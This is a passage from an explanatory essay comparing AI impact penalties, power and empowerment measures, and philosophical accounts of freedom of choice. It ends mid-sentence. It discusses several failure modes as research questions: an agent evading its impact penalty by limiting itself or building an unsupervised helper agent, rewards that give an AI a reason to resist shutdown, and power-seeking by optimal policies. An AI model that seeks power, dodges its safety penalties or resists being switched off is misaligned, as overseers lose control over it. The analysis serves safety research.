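| AUP with starting-state baseline | pass | pass | fail | pass | fail |
| AUP with inaction baseline | pass | pass | pass | fail | pass |
| AUP that penalizes only losses | pass | pass | fail | pass | pass |
| AUP without a model of the grid | pass | pass | fail | pass | pass |
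| Relative reachability | pass | pass | fail | fail | pass |
| No penalty | fail | fail | fail | pass | pass |

The version of AUP without a model failed on the off switch because it looked only one step ahead. Suppose the auxiliary goal is to stay switched on, with the experiment's discount factor of 0.996. Disabling the switch now is worth 250, while doing nothing now and disabling it at the next step is worth 249. The penalty for disabling it now is therefore only 1, although the real difference between staying on and being off is 250. Full AUP simulated both courses of action nine steps ahead, far enough to include the shutdown, but this required a perfect model of the grid.

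Turner and colleagues varied the number of auxiliary goals and found that five were enough. They take this as evidence that an agent's abilities to achieve different goals tend to rise and fall together. Their comparison with relative reachability is less informative, because that method used an inaction baseline and penalized only losses. They expect that relative reachability would also pass all five tests if it used their baseline and penalized gains as well, so the experiment supports those two choices more than it supports using goals instead of states.

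The penalty could also keep the agent from finishing the task. Reaching the target square ended the episode, after which the agent could achieve no auxiliary goal. The penalty then equalled the scale, so the reward for success was $1-\lambda$, and the agent never finished when $\lambda$ was above 1.

### SafeLife

A year later, *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) tested AUP in SafeLife, a game based on Conway's Game of Life. Cells live or die depending on how many of their neighbours are alive, and the agent can disturb a pattern just by walking up to it. The game has billions of possible states, compared with dozens in the earlier grids. The agent earned rewards for creating or removing cells of certain colours, and the researchers separately measured how much it disturbed green cells, which did not affect its reward.

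An agent would take far too long to learn how to pursue a random goal over billions of states. The researchers instead had it wander at random for 100,000 steps and trained a network to compress what it saw into a single number. The only auxiliary goal was to make that number high. Over the next million steps, the agent learned to predict how well it could achieve that goal. It then trained on its task with the penalty.

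| Task | Reward, compared with no penalty | Side effects, compared with no penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Create cells, few green patterns | higher | 28% |
| Create cells, more green patterns | lower | 63% |
| Create cells, while others appear at random | 111% | 39% |
| Remove red cells | about the same | about 75% |

A single auxiliary goal was enough to reduce side effects in every task, but that goal summarized what the agent had seen, so it was not entirely arbitrary. When the researchers used a random projection of the agent's view instead, side effects fell by nearly half in the task where cells appeared at random, but only slightly in the others. A cruder penalty on any change from the starting state protected the green cells better than AUP in two of the tasks. In the task where cells appeared at random, however, the agent with that penalty wandered and usually earned no reward.

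Turner and colleagues also found that adding auxiliary goals did not help the way it had on the small grids, and that a large enough $\lambda$ made the agent stop moving.

These experiments are now mainly of historical interest, since the agents were tiny networks trained on a single game. In his dissertation, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, Turner (2022) says he has no method that reliably prevents AI agents from seeking power. He also describes side effects as a problem of timing. A person tells the AI its real objective only after it has begun to act, so until then it should do well on average across the plausible objectives. This makes AUP look like a rough substitute for an assistance game, in which open options are useful because the person will later say what she wants.

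In *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, Overman and Bayati (2026) adapt the penalty to language-model agents. They replace the values of auxiliary goals with scores from a panel of overseers and adjust $\lambda$ as mistakes are discovered. This addresses three limitations they find in AUP: the AI must compute what it could achieve on every auxiliary goal, designers have no principled way to choose $\lambda$, and there is no guarantee about how often harm will occur. However, the adapted penalty measures how differently the overseers rate an action and a cautious default, so it no longer measures open options.

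### Future tasks

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020) argue in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* that side effects matter because someone may later want the AI to do something else in the same place. For example, a robot that breaks a vase cannot later put flowers in it. Their method gives the AI a bonus for how well it could perform possible next tasks, averaged over many of them. Each task is to reach some goal state, and it is worth $\gamma^{N}$ if the AI needs $N$ steps.

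On its own, this bonus leads the AI to interfere. One example is a world with two states, in which the first will turn irreversibly into the second unless the AI prevents it. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the AI gains by preventing the change unless the task of reaching the second state is at least ten times as likely as the task of reaching the first.

The remedy is to imagine a reference agent that has followed the baseline, usually doing nothing, while the AI worked. Both set out for the same goal state, and the AI gets credit only when both have arrived. If the AI needs $N_i$ steps for task $i$ and the reference agent needs $N'_i$, the task is worth

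$$\gamma^{\max(N_i,\,N'_i)}$$

If the reference agent needs three steps to reach the goal, the AI gets at most $0.9^3 \approx 0.73$, even if it could get there sooner. If the reference agent needs five steps, the most the AI can get is about 0.59. If the customer has eaten the sushi in the reference world, any task that requires the sushi is worth 0 whatever the AI does, so the AI gains nothing by taking the sushi.

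Krakovna and colleagues prove that in a deterministic environment, where every action has exactly one result, no policy earns a larger bonus than the baseline does. The larger of $N_i$ and $N'_i$ is never less than $N'_i$, and a longer delay never increases the value, so

$$\gamma^{\max(N_i,\,N'_i)} \le \gamma^{N'_i}$$

The right-hand side is what the AI would get by following the baseline. Since the inequality holds for every task at every step, it also holds for the total. An AI with no task of its own therefore has no incentive to interfere.

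The proof does not cover environments with chance events. Krakovna and colleagues describe a person who walks into a room and knocks over a vase 10 per cent of the time. The AI should not stop her when she is going to knock it over, and it should not break the vase itself when she is not. It therefore has to compare its effects with what would have happened on that occasion, not with an average. A simulator can replay the same random events with a different action, but the researchers do not know how to do this in the real world.

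The method was effective on small grids. The robot took the sushi in every episode without the reference agent and in none with it. A neural-network approximation, needed for larger problems, reduced interference from 0.64 instances per episode to 0.05. In the hardest puzzle, an agent using it still caused about one side effect per episode, compared with three for an agent without the bonus. The researchers tuned this method more realistically than relative reachability was tuned, by choosing the largest bonus that still let the agent do its task.

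The reference agent also removes credit for helping. In the three-room example, opening the doors (UNLOCK) brings every room a step closer than waiting does, so the unmodified bonus would reward it. With WAIT as the baseline, UNLOCK earns no more than doing nothing.

### Good and bad offsetting

The future-task method returns to the inaction baseline because the stepwise baseline has its own flaw. Suppose a robot opens the front door to go shopping, and the wind will knock over a vase if the door stays open. With the stepwise baseline, the robot is penalized for the predicted breakage when it opens the door, whether or not it then closes it. Once the robot is outside, the vase will break if it does nothing, so it has no reason to go back and close the door. With the inaction baseline it does have a reason, because the vase would be intact if the robot had stayed at home.

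However, the inaction baseline also gives the robot a reason, once again, to return the rescued vase to the conveyor belt. Krakovna and colleagues suggest fixing this with a task reward that the robot earns at every step while the vase is safe, so that it would lose reward by putting the vase back. This seems reasonable, since designers have to specify what counts as success anyway.

Lindner and colleagues raise three objections. A reward large enough to prevent offsetting may also make the AI ignore other harm in the states it is trying to maintain. Many tasks have no finished state to reward. And an AI that keeps earning reward after it has finished its task has a reason to resist being switched off. They conclude that offsetting is still unsolved and that researchers need a new baseline that lets the robot close the door but not put the vase back.

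### When doing nothing is dangerous

All of these methods except the starting-state baseline assume that doing nothing is a sensible comparison, which it isn't for an AI driving a car. Krakovna and colleagues note that on a winding road, doing nothing at any moment would lead to a crash. If the AI spills coffee in the car, it gets no penalty, because the coffee would have spilled in the crash anyway. Designers could use "follow the road" as the baseline, but they would need a different safe default for every kind of work.

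Small actions can also have large, unpredictable consequences. Lindner and colleagues point out that in a chaotic environment almost anything the AI does, even moving around, eventually produces a very different world from the one in which it stood still. A strong penalty on such differences stops the AI from acting at all, while a weak one lets it act but does not distinguish a harmless change in the weather from a hurricane. Better prediction makes this worse because a more capable AI foresees more of the differences.

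A common proposal is to penalize only harmful changes. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) does this while keeping the stepwise baseline. But the AI then needs a standard of harm, and a general penalty was appealing in large part because designers would not have to supply one.

### Helper agents and self-imposed limits

The AUP penalty depends on what the AI could do later, so an AI can reduce it by limiting its own future actions. *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* gives the example of a robot that is penalized for coming too close to a button, because it could then press the button more easily. If the robot makes itself unable to turn, it gives up that ability and can go straight past the button without penalty.

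Building a helper is a more worrying way to do the same thing. If the AI creates a second agent that it doesn't fully control, the helper's abilities may not count as the AI's own, so the helper can act with far fewer restrictions while the penalty stays low. Adding more auxiliary goals makes this harder but does not rule it out.

One possible repair is to use the AI's main task as the auxiliary goal. A helper that made the task easier would then raise the AI's attainable value for that goal, and so raise its penalty. But ordinary progress on the task can also raise the penalty, so designers would have to decide how much progress to allow.

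### Whose options the penalty protects

The most serious objection is that these methods protect the AI's options rather than people's, which is a problem even if the AI finds no loopholes. In AUP, $Q_i$ is the value that the AI could attain. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) makes the same criticism of AUP and the future-task method, which protect "the agent's own options". Relative reachability has this fault too, because it measures which states the AI can reach.

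This often makes little difference. A broken vase is lost to both the robot and its owner, and neither can easily retrieve a crate from a corner. But suppose the person in the hall starts with all three doors open, and the assistant fits locks and keeps the only keys. It can still take her to any room, so every auxiliary goal remains attainable and the penalty is 0, even though she can no longer go anywhere without its help.

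Several researchers have tried to include other people's interests directly. In *Towards Empathic Deep Q-Learning* (2019), the agent judges another's situation by the rewards it would expect in their place. This is risky if the agent and the other person want different things. The paper presents the approach as a complement to general penalties on impact. *Be Considerate* (2021) has the agent consider others' future welfare and agency, and lets designers weight individuals or groups differently.

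These repairs give up some of the original simplicity. To preserve a person's options, the AI needs a model of what she can do and how she would go about it, as it does for goal-attainment power. If it affects several people, it also needs a way to weigh their options against each other. A penalty on a person's lost options would then count against both the new locks and FETCH. But in the original example the doors start closed, so the penalty would still give the assistant no reason to open them.

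## Whether options matter beyond satisfying later preferences

To justify giving someone a new option, an assistant's designers have to explain why options are valuable. The obvious reason is that she may later want to use them. If that is the only reason, options are a form of insurance. Capabilities, empowerment and preserved options would then be ways of satisfying preferences with incomplete information, and preference satisfaction would be the only real target.

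### The reduction argument

The argument for this conclusion has five steps:

1. An option benefits a person only through what she gets if she takes it.
2. Nobody knows for certain which options she will want.
3. She will choose later, when she knows more, and will take the option she then prefers.
4. An extra option is therefore worth the chance that she will prefer it, multiplied by how much better it is than her next-best option.
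5. An assistant that maximizes her expected satisfaction already counts this gain, so it needs no separate target.

In the three-room example, suppose she never takes a wrong turning. If the doubtful assistant opens only the kitchen door, she has a 0.70 chance of getting what she wants. Opening the study door as well raises this to 0.90, and adding the garden door raises it to 1. The garden door is therefore worth 0.10, the probability that she wants the garden. The same door is worth 0.02 to the confident assistant, and it would be worth nothing to an assistant certain that she wanted the kitchen.

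The same reasoning underlies AUP, since *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* (2022) proves that an agent that learns its true objective late should stay able to complete many plausible objectives.

Few people would deny that the future is uncertain. It is less clear that people will choose well later, but a defender of the argument can allow for their mistakes by giving each option a lower value. The main dispute is over the first step, that options matter only for satisfying later preferences. Someone who values freedom for its own sake thinks an option can be worth having even if she never takes it.

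### Kreps's theorem

The economist David Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, gave this reasoning a mathematical form. He considered someone who picks a menu now and one item from it later. If she already knows her tastes, she can rank menus by their best item, and combining two menus gives her nothing better than the better of the two. Kreps wanted to account for people who strictly prefer the combination. His theorem has three conditions:

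- She can compare any two menus, and her rankings are transitive.
- Adding items never makes a menu worse.
- If adding certain items to a menu makes no difference to her, it still makes no difference after the menu has grown in other ways.

With a finite number of items, her ranking meets these conditions exactly when there is a set of possible future tastes $s$, and a number $u(x,s)$ for each item $x$ under each taste, such that she ranks every menu $A$ by

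$$V(A) = \sum_{s} \max_{x \in A} u(x,s)$$

The formula adds up the value of $u$ for the best item on the menu under each possible taste. $u$ already includes the probability of each taste.

Suppose someone is choosing a lunch menu for tomorrow. There is a 60 per cent chance of a cold day, when she would prefer soup, and a 40 per cent chance of a warm one, when she would prefer salad.

| Menu | Value on a cold day | Value on a warm day | Expected value |
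|---|---|---|---|
| Soup | 10 | 2 | 6.8 |
| Salad | 4 | 8 | 5.6 |
| Soup and salad | 10 | 8 | 9.2 |

If she had to commit to one dish today, she would choose soup, but also having salad on the menu is worth another 2.4 to her. If she knew the day would be cold, the salad option would be worth nothing.

Kreps's theorem cannot distinguish a person who wants insurance against changes in her tastes from one who likes choice for its own sake. It seems to vindicate the reduction because anyone whose liking for flexibility meets the three conditions behaves as if she were unsure of her future tastes, but she need not actually be unsure. Someone who ranks menus purely by how many items they have, because she enjoys having a choice, also meets the conditions, even if she knows she will order soup every time. The formula fits her if it includes one imaginary taste for each item, under which that item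 is worth 1 and everything else 0, so that a menu of ten scores 10.

The formula also does not determine how likely she thinks each taste is, because a 60 per cent chance of 10 contributes as much as a 30 per cent chance of 20. *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space* (Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini, 2001) considers a richer set of menus and shows that the set of possible future tastes is then essentially unique. This version also lets her prefer a smaller menu, as a dieter might.

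A better test is to watch what a person later chooses. Ahn and Sarver compare the tastes implied by a person's choice of menu with those implied by what she then picks from it, and they give the conditions under which the two match. When they match, any option she would pay to keep is one she sometimes picks. Someone who pays extra every day for a menu with salad and never picks the salad has either misjudged her own tastes or values something besides the food.

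### POWER as an average over goals

AI researchers have proved related results about agents whose goals are unknown. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, define an agent's power as its ability to achieve a range of goals. Their measure, POWER, is

$$\text{POWER}(s) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\; \mathbb{E}_{R}\big[\,V^{*}_{R}(s) - R(s)\,\big]$$

Here $R$ is a reward function drawn from some distribution, and $V^{*}_{R}(s)$ is the most reward the agent could expect from state $s$ if $R$ were its goal. The formula subtracts the reward for $s$ itself because the agent has no control over where it already is. The factor in front keeps the result finite when $\gamma$ is close to 1.

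Suppose the reward of each state is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, independently of the others. An agent stuck in one state forever has a POWER of 1/2, the average reward. If it can settle in whichever of two states is better, its POWER is 2/3, the average of the larger of two random draws. With $k$ states to choose from, its POWER is $k/(k+1)$, which is 3/4 for three states and about 0.91 for ten, so each new option adds less than the one before. An option the agent can use only part of the time also adds less. If it can visit the second state only every other step, its POWER is about 0.58 when $\gamma$ is near 1, halfway between 1/2 and 2/3.

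Turner and colleagues prove that in environments with certain symmetries, most reward functions make it optimal to keep a range of options available. Suppose an agent can go left or right, and the right side contains a copy of everything on the left and more. For any goal that favours going left, swapping the rewards of matching states produces a goal that favours going right, but some goals that favour going right have no such counterpart on the left. In his dissertation, Turner extends the theorems to many non-optimal decision procedures.

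POWER fits the reduction well because it measures only goal satisfaction, averaged over the goals an agent might have. The result depends on which goals go into the average. As Turner and colleagues point out, if the only possible goal is to be in a dead end, the dead end has the most POWER. Likewise, locking a person in the kitchen doesn't reduce her POWER if the kitchen is the only place she could possibly want to be.

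### The theorem behind effective empowerment

The theorem that Myers and colleagues prove about effective empowerment and reward applies to long horizons, with $\gamma$ close enough to 1:

$$\sqrt{\mathcal{E}} \;\le\; \frac{\beta}{e}\; \mathcal{J}$$

$\mathcal{E}$ is her effective empowerment, added up over time with a discount. $\mathcal{J}$ is her expected reward, averaged over the goals she might have and scaled to lie between 0 and 1. $\beta$ measures how reliably she picks the better action, and $e$ is about 2.718. Her expected reward $\mathcal{J}$ is therefore at least $(e/\beta)\sqrt{\mathcal{E}}$.

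The proof connects the two quantities through what her actions reveal about her goal. Over a long enough horizon, her actions can carry no more information about where she ends up than about her goal. They reveal much about her goal only if some actions are worth clearly more to her than others, since otherwise she would choose almost at random. Some actions can be worth clearly more only if she can expect a substantial reward.

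The theorem has two main assumptions. The first is that her possible goals are spread evenly over all states. Myers and colleagues say that for other distributions the argument needs a correction favouring the states people are more likely to want, which requires information about preferences. The second is that she can eventually reach every state. The proof uses this to conclude that her distant future does not depend on where she is now or what she does next. That conclusion would be false if an assistant had permanently shut her in the kitchen, the kind of loss that defenders of options worry about most.

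The guarantee also concerns only an average over imagined goals, which can rise while this person's prospects fall. If every room is equally likely to be her goal, the average chance of success is 1/3 with FETCH and 0.90 with UNLOCK, but UNLOCK is still the worse choice for the woman in the confident version. A higher lower bound also does not always mean a higher reward. An assistant could raise the guaranteed minimum from 0.1 to 0.2 while her actual average reward fell from 0.6 to 0.4.

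The bound also weakens as a person becomes more rational, which corresponds to a higher $\beta$. If effective empowerment $\mathcal{E}$ is 0.04, average reward must be at least 0.54 when $\beta$ is 1, but only 0.054 when $\beta$ is 10. A more rational person may also have more effective empowerment, but it would have to grow with the square of $\beta$ to keep the guarantee the same. The theorem gives some reason to think that empowerment and reward go together, but it would not justify replacing one with the other.

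### Do long-term goals converge on power?

A more ambitious argument comes from Cannell (2022), in *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need*. It starts from the familiar point that very different goals require many of the same things. Cannell argues that the further ahead people plan, the more their best plans resemble each other, and that in the long run nearly all of them begin by gaining power. Let $V$ be what a person really values, $P$ her power, and $w_t$ the state of the world at time $t$. Then as $\gamma$ approaches 1,

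$$\text{plan}\Big(\sum_t \gamma^t P(w_t)\Big) \approx \text{plan}\Big(\sum_t \gamma^t V(w_t)\Big)$$

On this view, an AI could make people more powerful and let them pursue whatever they turn out to value. It would not need a detailed model of what humanity will want in a thousand years. Such a model would probably be wrong, because values drift and small errors compound.

Cannell includes "almost" in his title to make an exception for short-term wants. A good dinner costs money and adds little to anyone's power, so he would have the AI learn people's short-term preferences in the ordinary way. He uses the distinction between short-term and long-term wants to answer an objection about Lunar Lander, where a copilot with too large an empowerment bonus hovered instead of landing. He thinks the game is too short for empowerment to converge with the pilot's goal. If fuel were limited and the pilot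 could live for years after touching down, landing would also be the most empowering plan.

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes objects that power is only a means. "Humans really do want to have fun, and not suffer," he wrote in reply to the essay, and they want these things as ends. In *My take on Jacob Cannell's take on AGI safety*, Byrnes (2022) argues that people gather power so that they can eventually spend it on friendship, beauty and fun. An AI that always wanted people to have more power later would never want them to spend it, and might even try to remove their wish to. For example, it might replace trust between friends with a more efficient system of contracts, then alter people so that they no longer missed the trust.

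Cannell answers that an AI built to maximize human power in 2048 would not care how people used that power in 2049. Byrnes agrees that this goal avoids his specific objection. Cannell would generalize the goal with a learned discount rate, a model of short-term wants, and a conservative definition of "humanity" that limits how far the AI may change people. But these additions require the AI to know a good deal about what people value. Byrnes suspects that good enough additions would make the empowerment term unnecessary, since an AI that wanted people to flourish could work out for itself that power would help them.

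Byrnes has the stronger argument in this exchange. Someone saving for retirement and someone who just wants the largest possible bank balance may make the same choices at thirty, but not at eighty. Different goals can require the same early steps, so convergence doesn't show that the goals are the same.

### Comparing power without knowing the goal

Cannell's argument also requires that an AI can compare power across situations without knowing what a person wants. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) examines the related idea that AI agents with almost any goal will seek power. He defines more power as the ability to bring about a wider range of probability distributions over outcomes. On this definition, an agent with a randomly generated goal is more likely than not to choose one situation over another if it offers everything the other does and more. If the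 range expands in every direction, the agent will almost certainly choose the situation with the wider range.

But most real choices open some possibilities and close others, and Tarsney proves that no complete ranking by power can predict what such agents will choose. His counterexample has three rooms. In one situation, a woman can veto a room, which leaves her a 1/2 chance of ending up in each of the others. In the other situation, she can favour a room, which gives her a 3/5 chance of ending up there and a 1/5 chance of ending up in each of the others.

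| Chance that she is satisfied | Veto a room | Favour a room |
|---|---|---|
| She likes every room but one | 1 | 0.8 |
| She likes only one room | 0.5 | 0.6 |

A person who is easy to please wants the power to avoid the worst outcomes, while one who is hard to please wants the power to pursue the best. Neither power is simply greater than the other, so an assistant that doesn't know which kind of person it is helping cannot tell which power would help her more.

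Tarsney thinks the convergence claim contains some truth and is most predictive for agents with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, which would let them bring about almost anything. Cannell's argument is also strongest in that case, because it concerns a distant future in which AI has made people enormously capable. It is weaker for people now because, as Tarsney notes, seeking power among many competing agents is risky and can rule out a quiet, private life, which some people want more than anything power could get them.

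### The same choice from a menu of one or ten

All of these results treat options as means to something else. To test whether options have any further value, imagine a woman who is certain to become a nurse. In one society nursing is the only career open to her, and in another there are ten. She would choose nursing in either society, do the same work and enjoy it equally. The main measures differ in how much value they assign to her having the other nine careers open.

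| Measure | One career | Ten careers |
|---|---|---|
| Kreps's value, if nursing is worth 1 and she is sure to want it | 1 | 1 |
| Effective empowerment | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| POWER, with rewards spread evenly from 0 to 1 | 0.50 | 0.91 |
| Empowerment, if she can enter any career without error | 0 bits | 3.32 bits |
| Goal-attainment power, if each career is a possible goal | 0 bits | 3.32 bits |

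Sen holds that having more options can leave a person better off even if she makes the same choice. Becoming a nurse when she could have been an engineer differs from becoming one because no other work is allowed, just as fasting differs from starving. A description of her life that mentions only her job leaves out the fact that she chose it.

In *A Measure of Freedom* (1999), the political philosopher Ian Carter defends a related claim, that freedom has "non-specific" value, meaning value apart from that of the particular things one is free to do. This value can be instrumental. Money is useful to people who don't know what they will buy with it, and freedom may be useful in the same way because nobody can foresee which options will matter. That part of Carter's view is consistent with the reduction. But he also thinks that freedom can be valuable in itself, and in the nurse's case only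 a claim of that kind could explain why the nine unused careers matter.

A defender of the reduction can reply that the example tacitly relies on uncertainty. Real people change their minds, and it is hard to believe in someone who never could. Our sense that she has lost something may just be our usual concern to insure against a change of mind, applied to someone who doesn't need the insurance. This probably explains some of the intuition. The explanation is less convincing if, at eighty, with no career decisions left to make, she still regards the life she chose as better than the same life without a choice.

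The other reply is that she prefers to have had a choice. Preferences in Russell's sense range over complete futures, so she can prefer a future in which she had ten careers to choose from. This reply keeps preference satisfaction as the target but abandons the first step of the reduction argument, because the nine careers she never takes now benefit her. To value a menu, an assistant with this target would have to predict what she will pick from it and also learn how much she cares about having a choice.

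The hardest case is a nurse who doesn't care either way. Sen and Carter can still say that her freedom has value, while a preference theorist has to say that she has lost nothing. Much seems to depend on why she has so few options. If she lives on a small island that only needs a nurse, it is hard to see what she could complain about. If officials have barred women from the other nine careers, she has a serious complaint, even if she never wanted any of them. This suggests that part of what people value as freedom is not being subject to someone else's control. None of the measures in the table take into account who removed the options.

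### How far the reduction goes

In most everyday assistance, open options matter only because they help satisfy later preferences. If an assistant is unsure what someone wants, that person will choose for herself later, and her tastes don't depend on what is available, then keeping her options open is a good way to satisfy her preferences. The assistant should protect those options less as it learns about her, and designers who want empowerment only as insurance should reduce its weight accordingly. Ordinary empowerment, goal-attainment power and POWER with a fixed spread of goals don't adjust for what the assistant learns. An AI that maximized one of them for the nurse would keep protecting the nine unused careers however well it knew her, as if they mattered in themselves.

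Some of that protection is still useful in practice because the assistant may be overconfident. Suppose it is 95 per cent confident that a person wants the kitchen, but such judgments turn out to be right only 80 per cent of the time. FETCH then succeeds with probability 0.80 and UNLOCK with 0.90, although the assistant's own calculation favours FETCH. A standing preference for open doors guards against errors that the assistant's probabilities leave out. This is still insurance, but an assistant that relied on its own estimates would insure too little.

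The reduction fails if a person values having had a choice, because predicting what she will pick then misses part of what she cares about. It also fails if the menu shapes her tastes, because Kreps's formula assumes the same set of possible tastes for every menu. If a girl grows up wanting only one career because nine others were closed to her, an assistant that checks only whether her later preferences are satisfied will find that she has lost nothing.

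## Which options count, and how to count them

An assistant that protects options for their own sake needs a way to tell which of two menus offers more. The simplest way is to count the items. In *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice* (Pattanaik and Xu, 1990), the economists Prasanta Pattanaik and Yongsheng Xu prove that counting is the only method that meets three plausible requirements:

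- All menus with a single item offer the same freedom, since none of them leaves anything to choose.
- A menu of two items offers more freedom than either item alone.
- Adding the same new item to two menus, or removing one they share, never changes how they compare.

Suppose the items are ways of getting to work. A bus alone ties with a train alone, so a bus and a bicycle tie with a train and a bicycle. A bicycle alone also ties with a car alone, so a train and a bicycle tie with a train and a car. A bus and a bicycle therefore tie with a train and a car, although the two menus share no items. Swapping one item at a time shows that any two menus of the same size tie. Bigger menus win because a bus and a train beat a bus alone, and adding a bicycle to both sides shows that three items beat two.

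Pattanaik and Xu thought this rule naive and concluded that at least one of the requirements had to be dropped. Foster (2010), in *Freedom, Opportunity and Wellbeing*, shows that the first requirement is mostly responsible for the result. He weakens the other two to require only that adding an item never reduces freedom, and that adding the same item to two menus never reverses their order. The only rankings that meet these requirements count items up to some limit and ignore the rest. With a limit of three, for example, a fourth way of getting to work adds no freedom.

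In the simplest case, where a person can bring about any of $k$ outcomes without error, two of the machine measures, empowerment and goal-attainment power, equal $\log_2 k$, whatever the outcomes are. They therefore rank sets of options the same way the simple count does.

### What a count leaves out

Sen compares a menu of three options that are "great", "terrific" and "wonderful" with one whose three options are "bad", "awful" and "dismal". Counting options ranks the two menus as equal. This problem comes from the requirement that all one-item menus tie, which means that having a wonderful job as your only option ranks the same as having a dismal one.

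Near-duplicate options cause a different problem. Pattanaik and Xu point out that a blue car and a train seem to offer more choice than a blue car and a red car. Even if a train alone and a red car alone offer equal freedom, adding a blue car to each should give the set with the train more freedom. Garnett (2016), in *Value Neutrality and the Ranking of Opportunity Sets*, gives the political example of a state that permits only heterosexual marriage but lets couples choose among many fonts for the licence.

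In *What's wrong with negative liberty* (Taylor, 1979), the philosopher Charles Taylor applies the objection to whole countries by comparing Britain with communist Albania, which had banned religion but had few traffic lights. Traffic lights stop people far more often than a ban on public worship would, so a count of restricted acts could make Albania the freer country. Taylor concludes that nobody can compare freedoms without judging which ones matter.

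### Weighting by value

The obvious repair is to weight each option by its value and add up the weights, but somebody has to set them. If the person's own preferences set the weights, it is hard to see why anything except her favourite should count, since she will take it and leave the rest. Foster says that mixtures of quality and quantity look ad hoc without an account of why unchosen items matter. Adding preferences to a freedom ranking also risks inconsistency. According to *Ranking Opportunity Sets on the Basis of their Freedom of Choice*, a consistent order is guaranteed only if her preferences already agree with the freedom ranking wherever it applies.

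The weights could instead come from a theory of what matters in a human life, such as Nussbaum's list. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Positive and Negative Liberty* discusses whether a measure of overall freedom would then add anything to the claim that people should have those valuable freedoms. Ronald Dworkin and the later Rawls thought it would not. They treated talk of more or less liberty as shorthand for a list of particular liberties.

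Foster offers a compromise that uses preferences without assuming that anyone knows which ones the person will have. One menu offers at least as much freedom as another if its best item is at least as good as the other's best item under every preference the person might turn out to have. His example is Kamala, a Bollywood fan who on some nights wants as much dancing as possible and on others as much fighting. She is better off choosing between the film with the most dancing and the film with the most fighting than between two films that fall in the middle, even though her two moods rank every pair of individual films in opposite orders. Adding one of Sen's dismal options to a menu that already has a great one makes no difference, as long as the dismal option ranks lower under every preference she might have.

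This method works only if someone decides which preferences are possible. If only one preference is possible, only the best item on each menu matters. If every conceivable preference is possible, the method can compare two menus only when one contains the other. Foster notes that averaging over those preferences, treating them all as equally likely, can lead back to counting. A plain count therefore makes most sense for an assistant that knows nothing about what people tend to want, but an assistant usually knows something about that.

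### Weighting by diversity

A new option could also count for more the less it resembles the options already available. As Garnett points out, someone who is sure that a blue car is her best way to travel may be wrong, and adding a train protects her against that mistake better than adding a red car. This holds without anyone deciding in advance whether trains are better than cars, so weighting options by diversity seems more neutral than weighting them by value. Garnett still defends keeping a plain count of options as one part of the measure, to stay neutral between people's values.

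However, how similar two options are depends on which features matter. Two cars that differ only in colour are nearly the same to a commuter but not to someone choosing a wedding car. Garnett observes that collectors can especially value having several very similar things. Deciding which differences to measure therefore often means judging what people care about. Fayard, Pirlot and Tsoukiàs (2025), in *On compromising freedom of choice and subjective value*, accept this and build each person's own preferences about diversity into the evaluation of her capabilities. Not everyone agrees that such judgements are unavoidable, and the philosopher Nicolas Côté has proposed a measure of diversity meant to be free of value judgements.

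### What the machine's model records

A machine that computes options from a model of the world still depends on these judgements, because someone, or some training process, has to decide what the model records.

The original version of empowerment measured how much an agent's actions determine what it later observes. In *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need*, Cannell describes two ways this measure goes wrong. In a world made of text, a command that echoes whatever the agent types would give nearly the maximum score, because every possible message produces a different observation. In a three-dimensional world, standing in front of a mirror has a similar effect. The agent sees every movement it makes but gains no influence over anything else.

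Cannell proposes measuring influence over the state of the world instead of over observations. This handles the echo and the mirror, but the results still depend on how finely the model divides the world into states. Suppose the kitchen in the three-room example has nine stools, and a new model records which one the person sits on. Once she is in the kitchen, she always gets the stool she wants. For AUP, every place in the model is an auxiliary goal, and the scores below are for the confident assistant with $\lambda = 0.1$.

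| | FETCH, kitchen as one place | UNLOCK, kitchen as one place | FETCH, nine stools | UNLOCK, nine stools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empowerment (bits) | 0 | 1.02 | 3.17 | 2.88 |
| Goal-attainment power (bits) | 0 | 1.28 | 3.17 | 3.16 |
| AUP score | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.90 |

An assistant using any of these measures opens the doors under the old model but shuts her in the kitchen under the new one, even though her situation is the same and only the number of places the model distinguishes has changed. Under AUP, for instance, FETCH used to rule out two of three goals and now rules out two of eleven, so the scaled penalty falls from $0.67\lambda$ to $0.18\lambda$. Turner and colleagues' results in SafeLife also depended on the choice of auxiliary goal.

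Heitzig and Potham recognize this problem for goal-attainment power, warning that a set of goals can distort the measure if it divides some goals into many more variations than others, or if some goals are much broader. As an alternative, they consider making every state in the model a possible goal. Nobody then has to write a separate list of goals, but the nine stools count nine times because every state is a goal. The judgement about what to count is still made, but as part of building the model. They also want independent critics to examine how finely the model divides the world.

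Sen's problem of dismal options also arises here, because Heitzig and Potham's axiom that the names of goals make no difference is close to the requirement that all one-item menus rank equally. If spending the night on the hall floor is in the set of goals, being able to do so adds as much power as being able to reach the garden.

### How many options to offer

Someone who makes mistakes can have too many options, even when the options are good. Cannell gives an extreme example from cryptocurrency. Anyone could type certain fairly short strings of characters today and gain control of billions of dollars. A naive calculation of channel capacity counts that money as already theirs, although nobody could work out what to type.

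One response is to let an option belong to a menu only partly. *Nicolas Côté on measuring freedom* (2020) describes a proposal of this kind for people with weak wills. Someone who could give up smoking but would probably relapse has the option of quitting only to a degree. Goal-attainment power works in a similar way, since a goal a person would reach half the time adds less to the sum than one they would always reach.

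Heitzig and Potham use this feature to work out the best size for a menu. Suppose a person chooses among $k$ items, each of which meets a different goal. Her reliability is $\beta$, as in the formula for annotators' choices in RLHF. The item she wants has weight $e^{\beta}$ and each of the others has weight 1, so she picks the right one with probability

$$C = \frac{e^{\beta}}{e^{\beta} + k - 1}$$

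All $k$ goals have this same capability, and her power is therefore

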